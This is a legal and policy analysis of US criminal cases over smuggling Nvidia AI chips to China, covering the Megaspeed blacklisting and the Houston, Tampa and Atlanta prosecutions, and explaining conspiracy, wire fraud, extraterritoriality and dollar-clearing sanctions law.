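Megaspeed is a Singapore company that rents out computing power for training AI models. It was one of Nvidia's biggest chip customers, and US officials have been investigating since 2024 whether it helped Chinese clients obtain chips they could not lawfully import, according to *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal* (Faisal, 2026). In mid-November 2026 the Commerce and Justice departments announced that Justice had taken the lead in a criminal investigation.

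Commerce put Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on the Entity List on 23 November, the first additions since October 2025. Officials will presume against licensing any sale to the seven. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security cited a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved in the diversion" of advanced chips, but did not say any diversion had occurred.

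That wording reflects how little proof an Entity List decision requires. A committee of officials from several departments decides, without a judge or jury, and the decision takes effect even if the foreign company never appears in an American court. The decision stops only future purchases and does not affect chips that Megaspeed already has.

The Associated Press' *Chinese CEO Working on Behalf of Megaspeed Diverted Nvidia Chips to China* (2026) called the December indictment the administration's most definitive allegation so far that Megaspeed had facilitated smuggling. But the indictment charges three men, not the company. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing and says it conducted "lawful business." Liang (2026) reported in *Megaspeed on US blacklist* that Singapore was still running its own investigation.

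Shao's alleged use of front companies may turn out to be important. Until November 2026, a genuinely Singaporean company generally needed no American licence to buy such chips for use in Singapore, so prosecutors can ask why anyone would disguise an order for Megaspeed. The defence might reply that suppliers had become wary of a customer under investigation, but that would not explain any shipments to China.

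Much of the press coverage has focused on alleged espionage. The Straits Times' *US blacklists S’pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) connected the listing to an espionage investigation involving Nvidia and Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman who, the company says, left Megaspeed in August 2025. China called the spying claims "groundless". The Justice Department has said it has no evidence that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, broke the law.

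### Operation Gatekeeper in Houston

In the Houston case, Alan Hao Hsu, a naturalised American from the city's suburbs, and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities. Nicholas Ganjei, the local US Attorney, called this the first conviction in an AI diversion case (KEDT, 2025). He described Hao Global as a shell with almost no assets of its own. More than $50 million in wire transfers from China helped pay for its purchases.

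According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. The Wire China reconstructed the deals from court papers. In October 2024, Hsu paid the computer maker Lenovo $10.8 million for 60 circuit boards, each of which can hold up to eight H100s. He told Lenovo's compliance staff that the end user was in the United States, but the real buyer was a company in Shenzhen. A courier collected the boards in North Carolina and took them to New York, then flew them to Hong Kong via Singapore. Nothing in the court papers indicates that Lenovo knew.

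Hsu's next customer was Fortune Global, a Hong Kong logistics company. It sent him $1.5 million on 15 January 2025, and two days later he paid Lenovo that amount as a deposit on a $55.6 million order for 800 H100s and 1,600 H200s. This time he named an AI company in Thailand as the end user. BIS agents intercepted the first batch in Atlanta in February.

The network then switched to warehouses around New York. Prosecutors allege that Fanyue "Tom" Gong, a Chinese citizen who lives in Brooklyn and owns a small technology company, ran a relabelling operation through a group chat. Workers covered Nvidia's name with "SANDKYAN", the name of a company that does not exist. Shippers declared the chips as "adapters" and sent them to Canada, and from there the chips probably went on to China.

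In May 2025 agents learned of a stock of chips in a New Jersey warehouse. BIS sent an undercover agent to talk to the workers, and soon afterwards agents quietly took the chips. The smugglers apparently thought they had been robbed. Someone connected to Fortune Global offered the undercover agent $1 million to return the goods but wanted them inspected first.

Benlin Yuan is a Canadian citizen who ran the Virginia subsidiary of a Beijing data centre company. Prosecutors say that he organised the inspection team and agreed to direct its members not to say that the chips were going to China. The team arrived on 27 May and compared the contents of the SANDKYAN boxes with photographs of Nvidia's labels while federal investigators watched on camera. The $1 million then arrived in a bank account that the government controlled. Three trucks came for the chips the next day, and agents detained the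 whole load.

Gong is charged with conspiring to smuggle goods, and Yuan with conspiring to violate the Export Control Reform Act. Both have pleaded not guilty. Yuan might argue that he thought he was helping a business partner recover stolen property. The government's best answer would then be the alleged instruction not to mention China, because it suggests that he knew why the destination mattered.

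Parts of the scheme took place in the United States, where Hsu bought the chips from a distribution centre in North Carolina and Gong's workers relabelled them in the New York area. On the foreign side, the charges that prosecutors announced in December 2025 named nobody at Fortune Global or the Shenzhen company. Hsu faced up to 10 years in prison at a sentencing set for February 2026. His plea agreement also included a warning that he might lose his citizenship and face deportation, according to CyberScoop's *As White House moves to send AI chips to China*.

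### A realty company in Tampa

The Florida case is much smaller, but its indictment has the most counts. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) summarises the charges against Hon Ning "Mathew" Ho, Brian Raymond, Cham "Tony" Li and Jing "Harry" Chen. Ho and Li owned Janford Realtor, a Tampa company that never took part in a property deal. Prosecutors allege that Ho and Li used the company to buy Nvidia chips and send them to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Raymond allegedly supplied chips through his Alabama electronics company, which had a licence to sell Nvidia products, according to Fortune (2025).

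The indictment covers four exports. In the first two, 400 of Nvidia's older A100 AI chips allegedly reached China between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped the other two, one of ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s and one of 50 H200s. The government wants to confiscate the H200s.

Ho faces four counts of violating the Export Control Reform Act, one for each alleged export, including two that failed, because the Act punishes attempts as well as completed exports. He also faces three smuggling counts, ten counts related to money laundering and one count of conspiring to break the export rules.

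The laundering charges are based on more than $3.89 million in wire transfers from China. Federal law defines money laundering to include sending money into the United States to promote certain crimes, such as smuggling, even if the money was legally obtained. A foreign customer can therefore commit an offence by paying an American smuggler. None of the four defendants is such a customer, however. All four lived in the United States, where agents arrested them in November 2025.

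Most of the evidence prosecutors have described is paperwork, including false shipping documents, fake contracts and the bank transfers. None of the four applied for a licence, although prosecutors say they knew they needed one. Public reports do not record a plea or verdict for any of them.

### The Georgia order that fell through

Prosecutors in Atlanta have charged three men over chips that never left the seller. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese national and two U.S. citizens charged* describes the case against Stanley Yi Zheng of Hong Kong, Matthew Kelly of New York State and Tommy Shad English of Atlanta. In October 2023 English, claiming to represent a company in Thailand, ordered 750 servers from a California hardware company for about $170 million. Of these, 600 contained chips that needed a licence for export to China. English signed a certificate that the servers were not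 going to China, and in January 2024 he transferred more than $20 million as part payment.

The plan failed after English asked the seller to add Zheng and Kelly to an email thread about an upcoming compliance review. The seller noticed that Zheng's company was in China and found it "odd" that nobody from the Thai company was on the thread. The chipmaker then tried to verify the end user in Thailand and could not. English tried again in April 2024 with another Thai company and an order for 500 servers, but that deal also failed.

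Much of the government's evidence comes from the defendants' own messages. Kelly's draft pitch to new partners mentioned customers in China, and Zheng told him to remove that detail because it would attract the US government's attention. Kelly replied that other people already knew, and *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) quotes Zheng as assuring him that "no one can hold it as evidence against us". In another message, English apparently referred to having faked company information weeks earlier.

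These messages matter because prosecutors have to prove willfulness, and Zheng gave an embargo violation as the reason for the deletion. The defendants may say that this was loose talk among men who never completed a sale, but the signed certificates and the $20 million make that hard to believe in English's case. Kelly's draft described China as a "banned country", which is strong evidence of what he knew.

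Zheng first appeared in court in northern California in March 2026 and was being held without bail in May. Kelly and English surrendered three days after his arrest. All three initially faced criminal complaints, the step before an indictment, for conspiring to smuggle and to violate export controls. Gerut reported in May that the government had until June to decide on formal charges.

### Why a conspiracy charge can succeed when nothing ships

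Conspiracy law punishes the agreement to commit a crime. Under the general federal statute, prosecutors must prove that two or more people agreed, that the defendant knowingly joined them, and that one of them took some step to carry out the plan. The step can be legal in itself, such as placing an order or paying a deposit.

The Export Control Reform Act has its own conspiracy provision, which does not mention a step toward carrying out the crime. In *Whitfield v. United States* (2005), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors did not need to prove such a step under a similarly worded money-laundering provision. Prosecutors can make the same argument under the Act, though they would hardly need to in the Georgia case. The Act also sets the same 20-year maximum for a conspiracy as for a completed export, so the Georgia defendants face the same maximum as if all 750 servers had reached China.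 A judge would consider the plan's failure when choosing the sentence.

A defendant can be guilty of conspiracy even if the government had already defeated the plan before he joined. In *United States v. Jimenez Recio* (2003), police seized a truck full of drugs and used it as bait, and two men came to drive it away. The Supreme Court held that a conspiracy does not end because the authorities have, unknown to its members, made success impossible. Yuan's position is similar. Agents already had the chips when he allegedly arranged the inspection, and under this decision that alone is no defence.

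Conspiracy charges also help prosecutors reach people who stay abroad. In *Ford v. United States* (1927), the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of men on a British ship off San Francisco who had plotted with people ashore to smuggle in liquor. The men had stayed outside American waters, but their associates had acted on land. Shao may never have entered the United States in connection with the servers, but if he conspired with Liaw, Liaw's acts in America can count as steps in their conspiracy. Prosecutors need this argument mainly for the smuggling and fraud counts, because Congress has already said that the export control statute applies abroad.

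In the Manhattan case, where servers did allegedly reach China, conspiracy counts let prosecutors present two years of orders as one agreement, without a separate count for each shipment. But prosecutors must prove what each man knew and agreed to, which is why they value messages and cooperative insiders so highly.

### Where the defendants are

The table covers all 14 people. Where a status has a date, it is the latest that officials or reporters have given.

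| Defendant | Alleged role | Charges | Home | Arrest and custody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Manhattan** | | | | |
| Yih-Shyan Liaw | Co-founder of the manufacturer, directed orders | Conspiracy to violate export controls, smuggle and defraud the US | Fremont, California | Arrest in the US, March 2026; awaiting trial |
| Ruei-Tsang Chang | Manager in Taiwan, directed orders | Same as Liaw | Taiwan | Not in custody; fugitive |
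| Ting-Wei Sun | Broker, staged dummy servers | Same as Liaw, plus conspiracy to obstruct justice | Taiwan | Arrest in the US, March 2026; guilty plea, October 2026 |
| Shuwei Shao | Financed and shipped servers for Megaspeed | Same as Liaw | Not public; Chinese citizen | Not in custody; fugitive |
| **Houston** | | | | |
| Alan Hao Hsu | Bought chips through a shell company | Smuggling and unlawful export activities | Missouri City, Texas | Guilty plea, October 2025; on bond in December 2025 |
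| Fanyue Gong | Ran the relabelling | Conspiracy to smuggle | Brooklyn, New York | Arrest in New York; in custody in December 2025 |
| Benlin Yuan | Organised the inspection | Conspiracy to violate export controls | Mississauga, Canada | Arrest in Virginia; in custody in December 2025 |
| **Tampa** | | | | |
| Hon Ning Ho | Co-owner of the front company | 18 counts: export control, smuggling, money laundering | Tampa, Florida | Arrest in Florida, November 2025; detention not reported |
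| Brian Raymond | Supplied chips | 12 counts of the same kinds | Huntsville, Alabama | Arrest in Alabama, November 2025; detention not reported |
| Cham Li | Co-owner of the front company | 4 counts of the same kinds | San Leandro, California | Arrest in California, November 2025; detention not reported |
| Jing Chen | Member of the conspiracy | 4 counts of the same kinds | Tampa, Florida (student visa) | Arrest in Florida, November 2025; detention not reported |
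| **Atlanta** | | | | |
| Stanley Yi Zheng | Partner with the China connection | Conspiracy to smuggle and violate export controls | Hong Kong | Arrest in March 2026, first hearing in California; in custody in May 2026 |
| Matthew Kelly | Recruited partners | Same as Zheng | Hopewell Junction, New York | Surrender, March 2026; detention not reported |
| Tommy Shad English | Placed orders, signed certificates | Same as Zheng | Atlanta, Georgia | Surrender, March 2026; detention not reported |

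Nine of the 12 people who have appeared in court lived in the United States. The other three, Sun, Yuan and Zheng, lived in Taiwan, Canada and Hong Kong but were arrested while in the United States. None of the announcements mentions an extradition. No one in these cases was arrested abroad, and Chang has avoided trial for most of a year.

The schemes are similar. Someone lies to an American seller, or to the American branch of a foreign seller, about who will use the chips. The chips then pass through a third country, usually in Southeast Asia, where buyers did not need a licence at the time. An American company or resident nearly always acts as an intermediary. Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, which appear repeatedly in the charges, are among the five countries for which BIS introduced a licence requirement in November 2026.

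In a similar, more recent case in California, agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a computer company near Los Angeles, on 1 October 2026. The U.S. Department of Justice alleges in *California Man Arrested for Smuggling* (2026) that he smuggled servers worth more than $300 million to China. Kovar (2026) reported in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* that Lui allegedly named false end users and sent the servers through Malaysia and Singapore, and that his company received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping firms in 2024.

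This pattern is not a reliable guide to chip smuggling in general, because prosecutors can most easily bring cases that have an American seller, American records and somebody to arrest. If a Malaysian company resells servers to a Chinese one, with no American involved after the first sale, the scheme might break the same rules without anyone being charged. Lennart Heim, an AI policy analyst, told The Wire China that many people had suspected smuggling through Malaysia or Singapore, and that it was surprising in Gatekeeper to find it going directly through the United States, where law enforcement is much more active.

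Prosecutors announced no wire fraud charges in the four cases, although each case involves a false statement to a seller. They evidently thought the export and smuggling laws were enough.

### Does licensing the H200 undermine the cases?

Ganjei's office announced the Gatekeeper charges on 8 December 2025, and Ganjei warned that the country that controls AI chips "will control the future". The same day, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell H200s to China, with the US government taking 25% of the sales, according to Axios' *DOJ: 2 men detained over scheme to smuggle Nvidia chips to China*. H200s made up two thirds of the chips in Hsu's order for Fortune Global.

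The argument that the government was about to sell the same chips itself is a weak legal defence, because criminal liability normally depends on the rules in force at the time of the act. The Supreme Court applied that principle to export restrictions in *United States v. Curtiss-Wright Export Corp.* (1936). It allowed the prosecution of a company accused of conspiring to sell machine guns to Bolivia in breach of an arms embargo, even though President Roosevelt had lifted the embargo before the indictment. Elly Rostoum, a former National Security Council staff member, made the same point about the chip cases to CyberScoop, saying the Justice Department still has to prosecute violations of the laws "as they existed".

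Exporters still need a licence for the H200 under the new policy, though they now have a better chance of getting one, so the change does not help a smuggler who never applied. It also does not cover every chip in the indictments. Some of the servers in the Manhattan case contained B200s, according to Patel, and Nvidia's chips of that generation remained off limits when the H200 decision took effect.

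Rostoum argued that licensing gives the government a further reason to prosecute smuggling, because officials can attach conditions to a lawful sale, while smuggled chips go to unknown users. This is a fair policy argument, but it does not support prosecutors' claim that the danger lay in the chips' computing power, since a licensed H200 is as powerful as a smuggled one.

Defence lawyers in Houston seem to have had some success using the contradiction. Judge Kenneth Hoyt ordered the Justice Department to hand over unpublished White House communications about the H200 deal in a chip smuggling case, almost certainly that of Gong and Yuan. Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026) reported that he withdrew the demand in June 2026, in an order that also delayed the trial.

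It is unclear whether the records would have helped the defendants much. Prosecutors have to prove that the chips needed a licence and that the defendants knew they were acting unlawfully, but not that the exports harmed national security. In *United States v. Mandel* (1990), the federal appeals court in San Francisco held that export defendants could not challenge the Commerce Secretary's decision to control a product. That ruling does not bind a judge in Texas, but he would probably give it some weight.

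The H200 decision is more likely to matter at sentencing, where a judge has wide discretion and can consider how serious it was to sell China a chip that the president now allows it to buy. The decision may also influence jurors, who do not have to explain an acquittal. That cannot help Hsu, who pleaded guilty two months before the announcement.

The decision does more damage to the American position abroad. The United States justifies its authority over foreign dealers partly on national security grounds, and taking a quarter of the revenue from an export gives others reason to suspect that its motives are commercial.

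## Wire fraud and lies told to American sellers

The chip cases so far all depend on a licence rule, which an administration can loosen, as this one did for the H200. Under fraud law, a buyer who lies to a company to obtain its goods commits a crime whether or not the goods need a licence.

### What prosecutors must prove

Congress passed the wire fraud statute, 18 U.S.C. § 1343, in 1952 and copied much of it from an 1872 law against fraud by post, as Petty recounts. Federal appeals courts, most of them numbered "circuits" that each cover a group of states, have since worked out the details. The Ninth Circuit's *15.35 Wire Fraud (18 U.S.C. § 1343)*, the model jury instruction for California and eight other western states, has four elements:

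1. The defendant knowingly devised or joined a scheme to obtain money or property through false statements.
2. The false statements were material, meaning that they could influence someone to part with money or property.
3. The defendant intended to deceive and cheat.
4. The defendant used an interstate or foreign wire communication, or caused someone else to use one, to carry out an essential part of the scheme.

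Until 2020, an intent to deceive *or* cheat satisfied the third element, according to the commentary in the Ninth Circuit's *Model Jury Instructions*. Now the defendant must intend both to deceive and to deprive the victim of money or property.

A separate provision, § 1349, punishes conspiracy to commit wire fraud as severely as the fraud itself. Prosecutors must prove that an agreement existed and that the defendant knowingly joined it. Like the conspiracy provision in the Export Control Reform Act, § 1349 does not mention any need for a step toward carrying out the plan.

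Prosecutors are as fond of the wire fraud law as they are of the older mail fraud law, which Jed Rakoff, a former prosecutor who later became a federal judge, called "our Stradivarius, our Colt 45". In a wire fraud case, they do not have to classify a chip, prove that it needed a licence or show that the defendant knew anything about export rules. That could matter for a Chinese-owned company in Malaysia that hid its parent company from an American seller in 2025, when the licence requirement for such subsidiaries was unclear. Each message, such as an email, can be charged as a separate count, and since 2002 the maximum sentence for each count has been 20 years in prison, up from five.

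Fraud charges also help with extradition. Treaties usually require dual criminality, meaning that the conduct must be a crime in both countries, and fraud is a crime almost everywhere. Werner Bruchhausen, a German citizen who smuggled American technology to the Soviet bloc, is an early example. A US grand jury indicted him in 1981 for offences that included export violations. British authorities arrested him in 1985, and a second grand jury then indicted him for wire fraud. Extradition law probably explains the change of charge. Bruchhausen was sent to the United States and sentenced to 15 years.

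### What the seller loses when the buyer pays in full

The Ninth Circuit overturned Bruchhausen's convictions in *United States of America v. Werner Bruchhausen* (1992). His American agents had assured manufacturers that their equipment would stay in the United States, and company representatives testified that they would never have sold it had they known the truth. But the manufacturers had received the full price. The judges decided that the companies had lost only control over where their products went after the sale, and that neither this control nor the US government's interest in stopping the exports was property under the wire fraud statute.

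Judge Ferdinand Fernandez agreed with the result but not with this reasoning. He wrote that an owner has the right to refuse to sell, and that if a fair price excused any deception, anyone could take other people's property by paying its market value.

In 2023 the Supreme Court seemed to move further from his view. *Ciminelli v. United States* concerned a contractor who helped rig the bidding for state-funded development work in Buffalo. Prosecutors relied on the "right to control" theory, under which it is fraud to deprive someone of valuable information needed for economic decisions. The justices unanimously rejected the theory because the wire fraud statute protects only traditional forms of property.

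In *Kousisis et al. v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court then agreed with Fernandez on the main point. Stamatios Kousisis managed projects for a painting company that won contracts to work on a Philadelphia bridge and railway station. The contracts required the company to buy supplies from a disadvantaged business, but the one it named only passed invoices along for a small fee. The painting was good and the state otherwise got what it paid for, but the Court upheld the convictions. It held that a person "obtains" money or property even if he gives something of equal value in return, so prosecutors do not have to show that he meant to cause a financial loss.

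The two decisions are compatible because they concern different losses. Ciminelli's alleged victim lost information, while Kousisis's victim handed over money. A chip seller that ships servers to a buyer who lied about the end user has handed over servers. Prosecutors should therefore describe the servers as the property at stake, not the seller's right to know where they were going. (What counts as property is a harder question for customers who deceive an AI company in order to copy its model.)

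Before *Kousisis*, prosecutors had to find something else that the seller had lost. In *United States v. Shih* (2023), an engineer named Yi-Chi Shih had ordered microwave chips from the American manufacturer Cree for a Chinese company. On an export questionnaire, he named a Los Angeles firm as the customer and stated that the chips would not go overseas. The Ninth Circuit upheld his fraud convictions because he and his colleagues had also used a borrowed login to enter Cree's design portal, which contained confidential information. Confidential business information is property, so the convictions were valid under *Ciminelli*, which the Supreme Court had decided two months earlier.

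*Kousisis* left materiality as the main limit but did not settle the test for it. Under the traditional test, a lie is material if a reasonable person would consider it important or if the liar knew that this particular victim would. The government itself proposed a stricter test, under which the lie must go to the "very essence" of the bargain. Shih used internal emails to suggest that Cree cared more about getting paid than about export compliance, and chip buyers may try the same argument. It is weak when a seller refuses to ship without a signed end-user certificate, especially if the sale would be illegal without it. It is stronger if the promise was one line in a long list of standard terms that the seller never checked.

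The theory is also weaker when insiders take part in the scheme. In Manhattan, prosecutors allege that a co-founder and board member of the server manufacturer directed the orders. Prosecutors could argue that he and the others deceived the company's compliance staff, but defence lawyers would ask how the company could have been deceived about something one of its most senior people knew.

A lie told to the Commerce Department only to get a licence is not wire fraud, because wire fraud requires a scheme to obtain money or property. In *Cleveland v. United States* (2000), the Supreme Court held that a state's unissued licences are not its property. Prosecutors can instead charge conspiracy to defraud the United States, which does not require that, as they did in Manhattan.

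Until a Supreme Court decision in May 2025, a wire fraud charge was risky even when the lie to the seller was clear. The Court listed the appeals courts for New York, California, and Florida and Georgia among those that had disagreed with the government about whether wire fraud requires financial loss. Three of the four main chip cases are in those regions, and much of the alleged conduct came before the decision. This may be one reason prosecutors announced no wire fraud charges in those cases.

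A defendant who lied to a California seller before May 2025 might argue that this was not wire fraud at the time under *Bruchhausen*. He would probably lose, because the Supreme Court reasoned in *United States v. Rodgers* (1984) that when appeals courts disagree, a defendant can foresee that the Court may resolve the conflict against him.

### How much has to happen on American wires

The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, held in *United States v. Georgiou* (2015) that the wire fraud statute applies abroad because it mentions "foreign commerce". That reasoning looks vulnerable because, as the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Will the Supreme Court Resolve the Circuit Split on the Geographic Scope* points out, the Supreme Court has repeatedly held that such references do not overcome the presumption against extraterritoriality.

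Other appeals courts apply the statute only to domestic cases. They agree that its "focus" under the Supreme Court's two-step test is the use of American wires, not the scheme behind it, but they disagree about how important the wires must be to the scheme.

The Second Circuit, which covers New York, has the stricter rule. *Bascuñán v. Elsaca* (2019) was a Chilean's lawsuit over money allegedly taken from him. The court held that the use of American wires must be a "core component" of the scheme and not "merely incidental". The rule did not help Juan Ángel Napout, a Paraguayan football official who took bribes over television rights. Petty notes that money from a US bank account paid for his luxury gifts and that the currency exchange for his cash went over US wires. The court upheld his conviction in 2020, and he received nine years in prison.

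The Fourth Circuit, which covers Maryland and Virginia, requires less. Lee Elbaz ran an Israeli company whose staff used false names and credentials to keep investors around the world putting money into "binary options", all-or-nothing bets on the price of an asset. Customers deposited more than $100 million. Agents arrested her while she was on holiday in New York, and a Maryland jury convicted her of conspiracy and of wire fraud over two emails and a phone call to victims in the state. In its final opinion, which FindLaw reproduces as *United States of America v. Lee Elbaz*, the appeals court upheld the convictions because the victims had received the messages in Maryland, without asking how important the messages were to the scheme.

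The Ninth Circuit is somewhere in between. In *United States v. Hussain* (2020), it upheld the conviction of a British finance director who inflated his company's revenues and then misled its Californian buyer in calls and emails from Britain. The court seems to have agreed in a footnote that incidental use of wires would not be enough.

The First Circuit, in Boston, suggested in *United States v. McLellan* (2020) that domestic conduct must satisfy every essential element, a much tougher rule. But the defendant ran his scheme from the United States, so the court did not have to apply the rule to a fraudster abroad. Elbaz asked the Supreme Court to resolve these differences, and it declined in October 2023, according to SCOTUSblog's *Elbaz v. United States* (2023).

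Elbaz's conspiracy conviction raised a further problem because she had agreed to defraud people in many countries. The Fourth Circuit upheld it only "in so far as" the object was domestic wire fraud. The judges had explained why in an earlier opinion, *United States v. Lee Elbaz* (2022), which they replaced that November without changing the result. A fraud carried out entirely on foreign wires is not a crime under the US Code, so agreeing to commit one is not a criminal conspiracy either. The court therefore set aside Elbaz's $28 million restitution order, which included foreign victims.

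Lawyers disagree about how far the Fourth Circuit's final opinion reaches. According to Burnham & Gorokhov's *Fraud Abroad?* (2022), it limits the conspiracy to fraud against people in the United States. The National Law Review's *Fourth Circuit Extends Territorial Reach of Wire Fraud Statute* (2022), written about the earlier version, warns that prosecutors could charge foreigners who defraud other foreigners and intend to use an American wire. The warning fits the court's logic better, because the test depends on the use of wires, not on where the victims live.

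### A false certificate from Kuala Lumpur

Suppose a reseller in Kuala Lumpur has promised 40 AI servers to a company in Shenzhen. In June 2025 he emails a server maker in San Jose, California, a signed certificate naming a Malaysian university as the end user. The company approves the order, he pays the full price by bank transfer, and the servers leave for Malaysia.

The reseller has a scheme to obtain property, the servers, and paying for them in full is no defence after *Kousisis*. The certificate is false, and it is material if the San Jose company would have refused the order without it, which a compliance manager could confirm in court. He intends to cheat in the legal sense because he uses a lie to obtain servers that the company would otherwise have kept. His email from Malaysia to California is a foreign wire communication, and it is essential to getting the order approved.

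The case is domestic under the Second, Fourth and Ninth Circuits' rules because an American victim received the lie in California and acted on it. The reseller devised his scheme in Malaysia, so his best argument would be the First Circuit's suggestion in *McLellan*, but a court in California would follow *Hussain*. The Shenzhen buyer is guilty of conspiracy too if he agreed to the lie. If he knew only that the servers were coming to China illegally, the export charge fits him better.

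(The dealer in the earlier example did not defraud the manufacturer at all, because he bought his server honestly.)

A conviction might not bring a long sentence. Federal guidelines base the recommended sentence for fraud largely on the victim's financial loss, and a seller that was paid in full has lost little or nothing.

The case would survive with fewer connections to the United States. If the reseller paid in ringgit into the company's Malaysian bank account, prosecutors would lose a possible count but could still rely on the email. The case would also survive if a factory in Taiwan built the servers and shipped them straight to Malaysia. The wire fraud statute does not require American goods, and the company in San Jose would still have given up its property because of a lie it received there. The origin of the servers may affect whether they need a licence, and so how much the seller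 cares about the end user.

The case fails if the seller is a Taiwanese company and both the certificate and the payment stay in Asia. Nothing travels over an American wire, so the fraud is foreign under the Second, Fourth and Ninth Circuits' rules, and the conspiracy charge fails too. Prosecutors might instead look to the Third Circuit's decision in *Georgiou*. A defendant who commits a crime wholly abroad can be tried in the district where he first arrives in custody, so flying him to Newark would put the case in the Third Circuit. But "foreign commerce" normally means commerce between the United States and another country, which would not include an email from Kuala Lumpur to Taipei.

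The reseller could still face an export control charge if the servers contained enough American technology. He could also face the fraud charge if the seller were the Taiwanese office of an American company and sent the certificate to California for approval. He might then have "caused" a domestic wire, provided he could reasonably have foreseen it.

### When the wire is only incidental

The email to Taipei might instead pass through a server in Oregon without the reseller's knowledge. Petty argues that basing jurisdiction on accidental routing infringes other countries' sovereignty, and that by calling these cases domestic, courts avoid deciding whether the statute applies abroad. He proposes that judges also consider parts of the statute that are easier to tie to a place than a wire transmission. A student paper described in the Transnational Litigation Blog's *New Paper on Extraterritorial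 Application of the Wire Fraud Statute* favors the Second Circuit's approach, which requires the domestic wire to be essential to the scheme.

The Second Circuit replies that its rule already excludes wires that are only incidental to the scheme. The Fourth Circuit relies on the wording of the statute, which punishes each transmission separately and does not require a completed scheme, only the intention to devise one. It reasons that Congress wanted to stop the use of American wires for fraud, whatever the target.

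The Fourth Circuit's reply explains why the wire matters but not why an accidental one should be enough. The court did not need to go that far in *Elbaz*, because Elbaz's staff were writing to and telephoning people in Maryland. The government also argued that her messages were not incidental. The Transnational Litigation Blog observes that the 2023 *Abitron* decision, which requires the relevant conduct itself to be domestic, gives defendants a better argument for the "core component" rule.

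Some courts also require, as a matter of due process, a link between the defendant and the United States. In *United States v. Davis* (1990), a drug smuggling case, the Ninth Circuit held that the link must be strong enough that prosecuting the defendant would not be arbitrary or fundamentally unfair. The Second Circuit finds a link when someone acting abroad aims to harm the United States or its citizens or interests. It added in *United States v. Al Kassar* (2011) that a defendant can have fair notice without expecting prosecution in the United States, as long as he could reasonably foresee prosecution somewhere.

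Fair notice is therefore easy to show in fraud cases, and most disputes will be about the connection to the United States. Elbaz objected on due process grounds before trial, but the judge rejected the objection because the indictment alleged messages to victims in Maryland, according to midpage's *United States v. Elbaz* (2018). The same objection would fail for the reseller who wrote to San Jose, who chose to deceive an American company.

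If he wrote to Taipei and the email only passed through Oregon, he would have a serious objection under *Davis*. Prosecutors might answer that he meant to supply the Chinese military and so aimed at American interests. That argument could satisfy due process, but it would not make the fraud domestic.

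## Sanctions and payments in dollars

A reseller in Kuala Lumpur who lies to a seller in Taipei on a certificate does not commit wire fraud under US law if the certificate and the payment both stay in Asia. But dollar payments seldom stay in Asia, because banks settle nearly all large dollar transfers between foreign customers through accounts in the United States. US sanctions law applies to what the American banks do with those transfers.

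The main statute is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, or IEEPA. After declaring a national emergency over a foreign threat, the president can use it to prohibit dealings by people, or in property, "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States". The Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) writes and enforces most of the resulting rules.

### One payment through New York

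Suppose a company in Dubai buys $2 million worth of servers from a dealer in Singapore, and is secretly buying them for an Iranian state company. The buyer's bank and the dealer's bank each keep a dollar account, called a correspondent account, at the same bank in New York. Settling a payment through such accounts is called dollar clearing. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *United States v. Guanghua* (2025) has a clear account of the process, which would go like this here:

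1. The buyer orders the payment, and the Dubai bank takes $2 million out of the buyer's account.
2. The Dubai bank tells the New York bank to pay the dealer's bank.
3. The New York bank subtracts $2 million from the Dubai bank's account and adds it to the Singapore bank's account.
4. The Singapore bank credits the dealer.

The American part of the deal consists of two entries in one bank's books. That is enough for the Iran sanctions to apply, because they forbid anyone to export services from the United States to Iran without a licence, and a money transfer is a service whether or not the bank charges a fee. In *United States v. Homa International*, an earlier case about transfers to Iran, the judges reasoned that the recipient plainly benefits from the work of sending the money.

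So the New York bank has broken the rules at step three, probably without knowing it. The Dubai buyer is not American and has exported nothing from the United States, but IEEPA also makes it unlawful to "cause a violation", and the buyer's order caused the bank to commit one. OFAC can generally fine the buyer without proving fault, but a criminal conviction requires willfulness.

Lawyers distinguish between primary sanctions, which bind Americans and transactions with a link to the United States, and secondary sanctions, which penalise foreigners for dealings that have no such link. The US government counts a dollar payment as a link, so it treats the Dubai case as primary. Some scholars think such cases are secondary, because their real purpose is to regulate trade between two other countries.

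The theory applies only if a sanctioned party is involved, which limits its use in AI cases. If the Dubai company were buying for an ordinary firm in Shenzhen, the servers might need an export licence. But paying for them in dollars would not violate sanctions, even if they were smuggled, because the United States has no general ban on dealing with China.

### How much enforcement depends on the dollar

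In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas pleaded guilty and agreed to pay almost $9 billion for clearing dollars on behalf of customers in Sudan, Iran and Cuba. Smaller companies outside banking have paid too. A tobacco manufacturer in Mumbai agreed to pay $332,500 for selling to a North Korean customer. The tobacco went from India to North Korea, and the only link to the United States was that the customer paid in dollars, through intermediaries in other countries.

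*Hiding in Plain Sight* (Abely and Anderson, 2026) reviews the 127 enforcement actions that OFAC published between January 2017 and January 2025. Dollar clearing was the only American link in 18 of them and played some part in eight more. These 26 cases were a fifth of the total but accounted for about 60% of the nearly $3.2 billion in penalties and settlements. Large banks account for much of that money. Penalties against banks also affect their customers, because a bank that has paid a large penalty tends to turn away customers who might cause another.

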